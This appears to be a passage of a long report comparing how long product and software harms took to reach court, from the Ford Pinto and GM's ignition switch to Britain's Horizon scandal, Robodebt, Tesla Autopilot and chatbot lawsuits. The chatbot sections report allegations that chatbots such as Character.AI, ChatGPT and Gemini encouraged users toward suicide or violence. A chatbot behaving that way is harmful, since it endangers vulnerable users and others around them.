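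Privacy and trade secrets are good reasons to black out a name or a formula, but not to seal a whole legal argument, as judges did in at least 31 of the 115 proceedings Reuters examined. In one case, the two sides persuaded a trial judge to seal 8,000 pages, but on appeal they defended the secrecy of only one page. Companies have also used the term "trade secret" rather loosely. When Patricia Kiser, a nurse in Mississippi, sued over her OxyContin prescription, her lawyer wanted to send the FDA 21 documents, including the script for sales staff. Purdue objected that they were confidential trade secrets, and in 2010 the judge agreed. In Massachusetts, Purdue's lawyers argued that disclosure would stoke outrage and embarrass the company, but Judge Janet Sanders allowed the state to publish its full complaint.

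The argument that sealing speeds up cases is harder to dismiss. Frances Hughes, West Virginia's chief deputy attorney general at the time, said the state accepted sealing to get the documents it needed without a long fight. A lawyer whose duty is to the client may be right to accept this. Abner Mikva, a former federal appeals judge, predicted that refusing secrecy could instead bring earlier settlements, because a company that could not count on it might offer a good settlement before discovery began. Engstrom and colleagues consider the question unresolved, but they doubt that judges would cut back discovery if sealing were restricted, because any privacy concern serious enough to block a document would also justify a protective order for it.

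Heritage's principle fits a dispute between two businesses better than it fits West Virginia's case, because the state sued on behalf of its residents, and the patients who had the most to gain from the evidence had no part in the lawsuit. Arthur Miller, a law professor whose 1991 article became a standard defence of court secrecy, had written that no data showed secrecy harmed public health. Miller told Reuters in 2019 that its analysis helped fill that gap, and that judges should explain why they seal anything relating to public health.

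The harm from sealing evidence is easier to trace with a single defective part than with an epidemic. In the late 1980s, a Remington hunting rifle fired without warning in Butte, Montana, and badly injured a boy, Brent Aleksich. His family sued, and a federal court sealed the file, which contained evidence that Remington had known about the defect for decades. In October 2000, 85 miles away, Barbara Barber was releasing the safety catch on the same model when it fired and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus. The Barbers had never heard of the Aleksich case. A judge partly unsealed the file in 2012 at their request.

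## How single vehicle and software cases hid a pattern

The Barbers had never heard of the earlier rifle accident because a court had sealed the file, but a dangerous product can also go unnoticed when no files are sealed. When a defect in a car causes a crash, the injury is immediate, lawyers know what such claims are worth, and a court may rule within a few years. But that court sees only one crash, which can usually be explained by something ordinary, such as speed or a wet road.

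### One wheel out of 80,000

In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the person who had sold it to them. In the best-known case, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (England, 1842), a mail coach had collapsed and injured its driver, and the judges ruled that the contractor who maintained it was liable only to the Postmaster-General, who had hired him. American courts made exceptions for products such as mislabelled poison, but the rule shielded most manufacturers. It also protected carmakers, because they sold to dealers rather than directly to the public.

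Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. In 1911 the wooden spokes of one wheel broke and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and not tested it. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court upheld the damages he won from Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a carmaker knows a carelessly built car is dangerous and that people other than the dealer will drive it, so it owes those people reasonable care. Courts in other states gradually adopted the rule, and nearly every American lawsuit against a carmaker now depends on it.

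Chief Judge Willard Bartlett pointed out in dissent that the same supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels and none had proved defective before. MacPherson didn't have to show that any of the others were weak, only that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect in his. So the judgment gave every injured driver a right to sue, but other Buick owners could not tell from it whether their own wheels were sound.

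### The Pinto

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in September 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush and puncture it. In May 1972 Lily Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles an hour, setting it on fire. Gray died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

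Evidence from inside Ford made the case much stronger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable, and Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that senior managers knew this when they approved the car. The jury also heard that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles an hour. In February 1978, after a six-month trial, the jury awarded the two families almost $128 million. The judge cut Grimshaw's punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in May 1981. The verdict came about seven and a half years after the car went on sale, and the appeal decision nearly eleven years after.

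In 1974, after other lawyers reported three deaths and four serious injuries to the Center for Auto Safety, the consumer group asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to order a recall of the Pinto. NHTSA thought that was too little evidence to open an investigation. It opened one only in 1977, after the magazine Mother Jones published an article based on Ford's internal documents, and it eventually counted 27 deaths in Pintos that burned after rear-end collisions. Ford agreed to recall 1.5 million cars in June 1978, four months after the Grimshaw verdict. The verdict added to the pressure, but NHTSA was already investigating, so it is hard to say how much difference the jury made.

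The 27 deaths also need to be compared with deaths in other cars. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, argued in 1991 that the Pinto was no more of a fire hazard than other small cars of its time and had a lower overall death rate than similar imports, though he did not think this excused the position of the tank. A list of victims can't show on its own that a car is unusually dangerous, because some people will die in any car that sells in the millions. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford in a criminal case over three young women who had died in another Pinto fire.

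### The ignition switch

In 2002, General Motors (GM) began selling the Saturn Ion, the first car with its faulty ignition switch, and two years later it put the same switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt. The key turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. If the driver then hit a tree, the airbag did not deploy, and the crash looked like the result of bad driving.

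GM knew early on that Cobalts were stalling but did not connect the stalls with the airbags. The engineer responsible for the ignition switch had approved it in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's own specification allowed. Colleagues reported the stalling in 2004 and looked into a fix, but closed the inquiry in 2005 because no solution seemed to offer "an acceptable business case". They treated a stall as an inconvenience because the driver could still steer and brake with some effort. In December 2005 GM told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

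In November 2004 Candice Anderson's Saturn Ion left a Texas road and hit a tree, killing her fiancé, Gene Mikale Erickson. She pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide in 2007. A court had dealt with one of the earliest deaths within three years, but had blamed the driver. GM had blamed the car in an internal review months before her plea, but nobody told her, and a judge did not clear her until 2014.

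A state trooper came close to finding the defect after a Cobalt crash killed two teenagers in Wisconsin in 2006. He noticed that the key had been out of position and the airbags had not opened, and he cited GM's advice about key rings. NHTSA had his report. In 2007 an official there proposed investigating the Cobalt's airbags, but a review panel decided that the car did not stand out from similar models. The panel missed the defect even though it had consumer complaints and the claims data that carmakers must send to NHTSA.

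The pattern was hard to see partly because the deaths were rare. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths, or about 12 a year over a decade in which more than 30,000 people a year died on American roads. Even if each of the 124 had happened in a different one of the country's roughly 3,100 counties, only about one county in 25 would have seen a case.

GM had also made the pattern harder to find. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but left the part number unchanged. GM's own investigators later noticed that airbag failures were less common in newer Cobalts, but the parts records showed no change to the switch, so they kept looking for other causes.

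Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt skidded on a wet road and another car hit it. The police thought she had been driving too fast. But her engine had cut out a few days earlier, and she had taken the car to a dealer. Her parents hired Lance Cooper, a local lawyer, and sued in 2011.

Cooper had two advantages over the police. The car's data recorder showed that the key had slipped out of "run" seconds before the crash, and pretrial discovery forced GM to hand over its records of the stalling complaints and the abandoned fix. Those records showed that GM had known about the problem with the switch, but they didn't explain why older and newer cars behaved differently. Cooper's engineering expert, Mark Hood, bought a replacement switch with the same part number from a dealer and took it apart beside Melton's. The newer switch had a longer plunger and a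 stiffer spring, which made the key harder to turn.

In April 2013 Cooper showed both parts to GM's engineer at a deposition. The engineer denied under oath that he had known about the change or approved it, but the parts contradicted him. GM settled with the Meltons that September for $5 million on confidential terms, and in October it obtained records from its supplier that confirmed the 2006 change. It announced the first recall on 6 February 2014, about ten months after the deposition. Cooper then wrote to NHTSA that the recall was too narrow, and by the end of March it covered about 2.6 million cars.

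Cooper had only one crash to investigate, while NHTSA had complaints from across the country. But he could demand documents, buy the parts and question the engineer under oath, and the parents' claim was large enough to pay for this work. If the claim had been smaller, or the family had accepted the police report, the switch would have stayed in place for longer. The Meltons' settlement was private, like others GM had reached over the Cobalt, so without the recall the next family's lawyer would have had to start again.

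No jury had found against GM over the switch before the recall. The first federal test trial over the switch to reach a verdict ended in March 2016. The jury found that the switch had made a Saturn unreasonably dangerous but had not caused the crash. GM won that case two years after admitting the defect and six months after agreeing to forfeit $900 million to end a criminal case.

### Horizon

British courts decided hundreds of cases that relied on a faulty product, and most of those cases made the problem worse. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the software company ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist.

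Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself, which it could do in England and Wales without the police or state prosecutors. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that courts had convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year in the seven years or so before the Horizon computer system. Between 1999 and 2015, the average was more than 50 a year. Either many more subpostmasters had started stealing when the computers arrived, or Horizon was revealing thefts that the paper accounts had missed, or something was wrong with Horizon. No court saw the total, so none had reason to choose among these explanations.

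Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, repeatedly rang the helpline about losses of about £25,000. The Post Office sued him, and in January 2007 a judge found that the losses were real. He defended himself without a lawyer, and legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster in Hampshire, and many others pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop theft charges, so nobody tested the software in their cases.

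Seema Misra told a jury in 2010 that Horizon might be wrong, and her expert asked for data on how it behaved in other branches. Fujitsu already knew of a bug that had affected about 60 branches, but the defence did not learn of it. The jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer hoped the result would discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". The Post Office could then cite each conviction as proof that Horizon worked, although none of the courts had properly examined it.

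The subpostmasters gradually found one another. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and that year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales in 2003, founded an alliance of people in the same position. In 2016 they began a group lawsuit, which grew to 555 claimants. Their lawyers sought Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing. A former Fujitsu engineer testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

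In the main judgment on the software, in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He called the Post Office's insistence that the system was sound "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Days earlier, the Post Office had agreed to pay the group £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs.

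The judgment did not cancel anyone's conviction. Courts quashed six in December 2020 and another 39 in April 2021, including those of Misra and Hamilton, but by the start of 2024 they had cleared only about 100 people. That January, ITV broadcast a drama about the scandal. The government then moved quickly, although Computer Weekly notes that the drama revealed nothing new. An Act of 24 May 2024 quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law. The government accepted that this might clear a few people who had stolen, because checking hundreds of old cases one at a time would have taken years and many subpostmasters could not wait that long.

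The dates below allow a comparison with the American cars.

| Event | Ford Pinto | GM switch | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1970 | 2002 | 1999 |
| Verdict or judgment that found the product faulty | 1978 (7 years) | 2016 (13 years) | 2019 (20 years) |
| First recall, or first convictions quashed | 1978 (8 years) | 2014 (11 years) | 2020 (21 years) |

### The presumption that computers work

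The courts trusted Horizon partly because English law presumes that a computer was working properly until somebody produces evidence that it was not (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A defendant can in theory rebut this presumption, but the evidence needed to do so was in Fujitsu's records, and a subpostmaster who asked for them had to explain what fault she was looking for. She couldn't do that without the records, so the court assumed that the computer was right.

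The law had once been stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the machine had worked properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the result. Baroness Chakrabarti described this history to the House of Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping the requirement in 1995. The Post Office supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, the year Horizon arrived, and courts returned to an old common-law presumption.

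Critics blame the Law Commission as well as the Post Office. *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, quotes a finding that the Commission misunderstood or misrepresented the main experts it cited, who had wanted courts to concentrate on reliability. The old rule, section 69, might not have saved every subpostmaster, because a court could have accepted a routine assurance from Fujitsu that Horizon was working, much as the jury in Misra's case believed a Fujitsu witness. But it would at least have put the burden of raising the question of whether Horizon was working on the side that held the records.

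Ministers have resisted bringing it back because nearly every prosecution now involves a computer, whether through a phone record or a breath test. They argue that requiring prosecutors to prove each one reliable would slow trials down. Parallel Parliament's record of Baroness Kidron's speech in the same debate shows that ministers from both main parties had used almost the same words. Kidron asked in response how evidence so pervasive could be allowed to stay above the law.

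The government asked for experts' views from January to April 2025. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, warned in a Ministry of Justice press release against a "no questions asked" approach to digital evidence. More than a year later, peers were still asking about the outcome. In February 2026 Chakrabarti withdrew an amendment that would have revived section 69, and in March she proposed a narrower one that would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely addresses the concern about delay, since courts would admit most phone records without argument.

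She withdrew that one too. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, told the Lords that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. He also cited examples from a letter the minister had sent. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process, and their criminal courts still function. The Bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, according to UK Parliament's website. The presumption survived the debate, and reform depended on the promised rules.

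New rules will help only defendants who know there is something to challenge. Misra argued the computer was wrong, but Hamilton pleaded guilty. Kidron asked in March how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system, a question that becomes harder to answer with AI-generated material (transcript from Parallel Parliament). A reform that left the records with the prosecutor would do little to help a defendant in Misra's position.

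### How separate cases become a pattern

In each of these cases, somebody had to find other victims to look for a pattern. Lawyers took their Pinto cases to the Center for Auto Safety in 1974, four years before the recall. The subpostmasters needed a magazine article and a campaigner to find one another, because the Post Office dealt with each of them alone and told many that nobody else had a problem. In American trials, judges usually let the jury hear about other accidents only if the plaintiff shows that they happened in a substantially similar way, which is hard without the company's files on them.

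Collecting cases does not reveal what went wrong in them. NHTSA had the Wisconsin report and national complaint data, and it concluded that the Cobalt was not unusual. Bates's alliance had dozens of members years before it won a judgment. The decisive evidence came from inside the companies: Ford's crash tests, GM's switch and its design records, and Fujitsu's error log. Access to internal records seems to have mattered more than the number of victims, since Cooper found GM's defect with one client and one crash.

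A large group still has advantages that a single plaintiff lacks. It can share the cost of getting the records, and a judge who hears its claims together can see that the same unlikely event has happened to hundreds of people. The judge in Castleton's case had to decide whether one man's losses were real, while Fraser had the time, the experts and the error log to decide whether Horizon could show losses that had not happened. Crashes involving driver-assistance software call for the same kind of inquiry as Fraser's, because each one alone can look like the fault of an inattentive driver.

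Large groups of claimants can also be wrong about the cause. In the 1980s hundreds of Audi owners reported that their cars had surged forward by themselves, and a 1986 television programme made the reports famous. In 1989 government researchers concluded that most of the drivers had probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Complaints prompt more complaints, and lawyers and journalists look for people whose stories match. A pattern of claims is therefore a good reason to examine the company's records, but it can't reliably replace that examination.

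An established pattern does not automatically help people who used a slightly different product. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran on single computers from floppy disks and also produced wrong accounts. Lord Beamish told the Lords that June Tooby, a postmistress in County Durham, had explained to a judge why Capture was at fault, and that the judge dismissed her out of hand. The government has agreed to compensate the Capture victims, of whom Beamish thinks there are fewer than 30, but the 2024 Act did not cover their convictions, which must go through the courts separately. The Post Office opposed the first appeal. In June 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that an influential group had said there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. By then the woman at the centre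 of the first appeal had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

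## How long harms from AI have taken to reach court so far

Horizon followed fixed rules, as did the automated systems that Australia and Michigan used to accuse many people of owing money. The Australian and Michigan systems were in court within a few years. Almost ten years passed before there was a verdict against Tesla over its driver-assistance software. Chatbots attracted injury lawsuits much sooner than social media did, but *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records on an app company's website, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The survey draws on federal dockets and state attorneys general's websites, which leave out most state-court filings, though a verdict against a chatbot maker would have been hard to miss.

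### Automated debts and fraud accusations

In July 2016 Australia's government began using an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half, the system assigned A$1,000 of income to every fortnight. The person therefore seemed to have hidden earnings while on benefits, and had to disprove the debt or pay it.

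Finding the flaw did not require a population study, because the legal question was whether an average could prove a debt. In March 2017, eight months after the launch, Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided that it could not. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government neither appealed nor changed the system, and it went on demanding money on the same basis for more than two and a half years.

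Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019 with the help of a legal aid organisation. The government cancelled her debt, which left her with little to litigate. Deanna Amato sued that June, and on 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt invalid, with the government's agreement. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a group action. He said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

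Michigan's unemployment agency started using a fraud-detection system called MiDAS in October 2013. For almost two years, the system could accuse people of fraud without any employee checking the case. The agency charged penalties of four times the disputed sum and collected them from wages and tax refunds. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated accusations, it found that 93% were wrong.

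Claimants first sued over MiDAS in April 2015, and a federal judge let most of that case continue in March 2016. Another group sued the agency in September 2015. That group spent years arguing about whether it had sued in time, and whether people could claim money from the state for breaching its constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court decided both points in the group's favour, in 2019 and 2022. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, nine years after MiDAS launched.

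The Robodebt case moved faster than Michigan's because the government conceded, and because every debt relied on the same faulty arithmetic, so one concession undermined them all. Michigan kept disputing whether its victims could sue long after its own review had shown that the accusations were false.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. The software steers the car and controls its distance from other cars, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. Three months later Gao Yaning died in China when his Tesla hit a road sweeper, and his father sued in Beijing in July 2016.

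American juries sided with Tesla at first. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose car had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. That October another California jury cleared the company over a 2019 crash that killed Micah Lee and badly injured his two passengers. Tesla argued that it had told drivers to stay alert and that human error caused the crashes. Cigarette companies had made a similar argument, that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it.

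The argument was weaker when the victims had never chosen to use the product. In April 2019 George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

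As in Brooke Melton's case against GM, data from the car was very important. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find a set of crash data. The lawyers hired a hacker, who recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found a copy on its servers. The company denied hiding the data deliberately.

Both the regulator and a criminal court had acted before the verdict. In December 2023, after a NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million American cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. In June 2023, a California court sentenced Kevin Aziz Riad to probation for a 2019 crash in which his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. Candice Anderson had also taken the blame years before GM did, although Riad, unlike her, was plainly responsible for supervising the car.

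### The first chatbot case

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in November 2021, and opened the service to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The main events in the lawsuits over injuries are these:

| Date | Event | What it is |
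|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google | Allegation |
| 20 May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's claims continue | Ruling |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | Allegation |
| 7 January 2026 | Garcia and the companies agree in principle | Settlement |
| 3 February 2026 | Judge groups 12 California cases against OpenAI | Ruling on procedure |
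| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Allegation |
| 12 October 2026 | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy | Neither ruling nor finding |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Allegation |
| 15 October 2026 | Garcia ends her case permanently | Settlement completed |
| November 2026 | Oregon sues OpenAI | Allegation |
| None by December 2026 | A court finds a chatbot maker liable for an injury | Finding |

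Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the app was defective and had caused his death. Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that an app is not a product under product-liability law.

Judge Anne Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she took Garcia's factual allegations as true. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that those words were speech.

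The judge also kept Google in the case, because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and helped build it into the app. The law professor Eric Goldman worried in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model liable for whatever other firms build with it.

Goldman thought the judge was clearly wrong about speech, because speech means stringing words together. He thought the harder question was who the speaker is, which the defendants had avoided by arguing only about listeners. He also thought an app's defects can't be separated from its content, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He has a good point about speech. On design he went further and argued that a missing age check can never be a defect, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring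 one. That argument became harder to make in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages.

No higher court has reviewed Conway's ruling. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE. The companies asked for permission to appeal, and Conway refused on 15 July 2025, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Her original ruling does not bind other judges, and it left open whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, whether the company had been careless, and whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders.

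Conway had set a trial for November 2026, when a jury was due to consider some of this, but the two sides settled in January. Moen found that the deal was part of a global settlement with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July. Garcia then dismissed her case "with prejudice", so she cannot bring it again. The terms are not on the public docket. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, still predicted lengthy litigation when the deal was first reported.

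Another Character.AI case shows how little the public may learn about a dispute. Two Texas parents sued on 9 December 2024. The companies invoked an arbitration clause, and in April 2025 a judge sent the dispute to a private arbitrator and paused the lawsuit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025). The arbitrator had issued a partial award by September 2025, but the public docket recorded only that the award existed. The parents dropped the suit in October 2026.

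Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy three days before Garcia's case ended. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Besides facing lawsuits, the company had lost its founders and dozens of other staff to Google in 2024 (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). It planned to keep operating while it looked for a buyer, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. Some states, including Kentucky, had also sued the company (Frances and Pierre, interview in Psychiatric Times, 2026). Bankruptcy usually doesn't stop a state from enforcing its laws, but the state has to collect any money through the bankruptcy court.

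### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, and the plaintiffs asked for a consolidated proceeding that would include the Raines' suit.

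The Raines objected to grouping the cases, and OpenAI supported it. San Francisco Superior Court approved the grouping on 3 February in *Order Re* (2026), added four later cases, and paused all twelve until a new judge took over. During the pause, the order barred motions to force OpenAI to hand over evidence. On 4 August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

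By December the group had grown to 33 cases, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for products. Judge Conway's answer about Character.AI does not settle the question in a California court.

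A case outside the California group may move faster. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, and lawyers blame his conversations with ChatGPT for both deaths. The suit over her death is in the group. His estate sued separately in federal court on 29 December 2025, and OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to halt that case until the state courts had finished. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

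Other plaintiffs were neither users nor relatives of users. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, families of the dead and injured filed seven federal suits in San Francisco on 29 April. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In *Gavalas v. Google*, the plaintiffs similarly allege that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged a user to commit a mass shooting and then suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides*.

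Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. These eight states shared lawyers, and their complaints have long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main accusation is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, which the states had also accused Meta of doing. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

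OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuits by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). If the states follow the strategy that worked against Meta, they will not have to prove what caused any one person's illness. Because they sued separately, their cases will not wait in a shared queue, but nine or more judges may now disagree about the same claims.

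The newest suit concerns harm that mostly has not happened yet. On 12 November 2026, online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them developing new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge may never consider the danger, because the groups must first show standing, which is difficult to base on a catastrophe that might happen.

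Outside the injury cases, courts and tribunals have ruled on what chatbots tell people. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$812 because the chatbot on its website had misstated its refund rules for bereaved travellers. Air Canada was held liable as a business that used a chatbot. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement.

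### The faster pace of copyright

Copyright owners have got further in court than injured people. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, thirteen months after ChatGPT's launch, and Judge Sidney Stein let most of the claims continue in April 2025. In January 2026 he ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs. Mondaq's *AI Reporter February 2026* (2026) reports that he rejected OpenAI's argument that its users' privacy should limit the search. His court is also handling the other copyright suits against OpenAI, sixteen in all, according to Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents people suing AI companies. By May 2026 the court had not decided whether training ChatGPT on newspaper articles was legal.

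*Bartz v. Anthropic* went from filing to settlement in about a year. Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He then let the plaintiffs represent a class of copyright owners and scheduled a trial for December. Anthropic agreed in September to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

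The first big loss for an AI company took almost five years to reach a ruling. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in May 2020 for using its case summaries to build a competing product. In February 2025 a judge rejected Ross's fair-use defence and found that it had infringed the copyright in more than 2,000 of the summaries. Ross had already shut down by then. Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) count the decision among the first to establish real doctrine on AI and copyright.

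Copyright owners have several advantages over Garcia or the Raines. They don't have to prove that anyone fell ill or why, because the copying itself is the injury. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes, so Anthropic could see before trial that it might owe more than it could pay. Some plaintiffs are also large publishers that can afford years of litigation. Bartz still ended as the injury cases have, with a settlement and no verdict, although the court published a ruling first.

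### Comparing the lags

The figures below are in years from each system's launch. They cover deaths, physical and mental injuries, and the debts and fraud accusations that Robodebt and MiDAS produced, but not copyright infringement or defamation.

| System (launch) | To first lawsuit | To first ruling | To first liability finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS (October 2013) | 1.5 | 2.4 | None; state settled after 9.0 |
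| Autopilot (October 2015) | 0.8 | No more than 7.5 | 9.8, under appeal |
| Robodebt (July 2016) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4, with the government's consent |
| Character.AI (September 2022) | 2.1 | 2.7 | None; Garcia's case ended after 4.1 |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 2.7 | 3.2 | None after 4.0 |

The Autopilot figure for time to a first ruling is a maximum because it uses the verdict in Hsu's case, and judges had made earlier pretrial decisions that are hard to trace. The ChatGPT ruling is the order that grouped the California cases, which did not address whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Carney's tribunal decision would cut Robodebt's time to a first ruling to 0.7 years, but it is not counted because the public could not read it.

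Only Autopilot and Robodebt have led to a finding of liability. The Australian government conceded a point of law in Robodebt, whereas Tesla disputed the facts of each Autopilot crash. The first jury to find against Tesla did so more than six years after the crash.

### Why people sued over chatbots so soon

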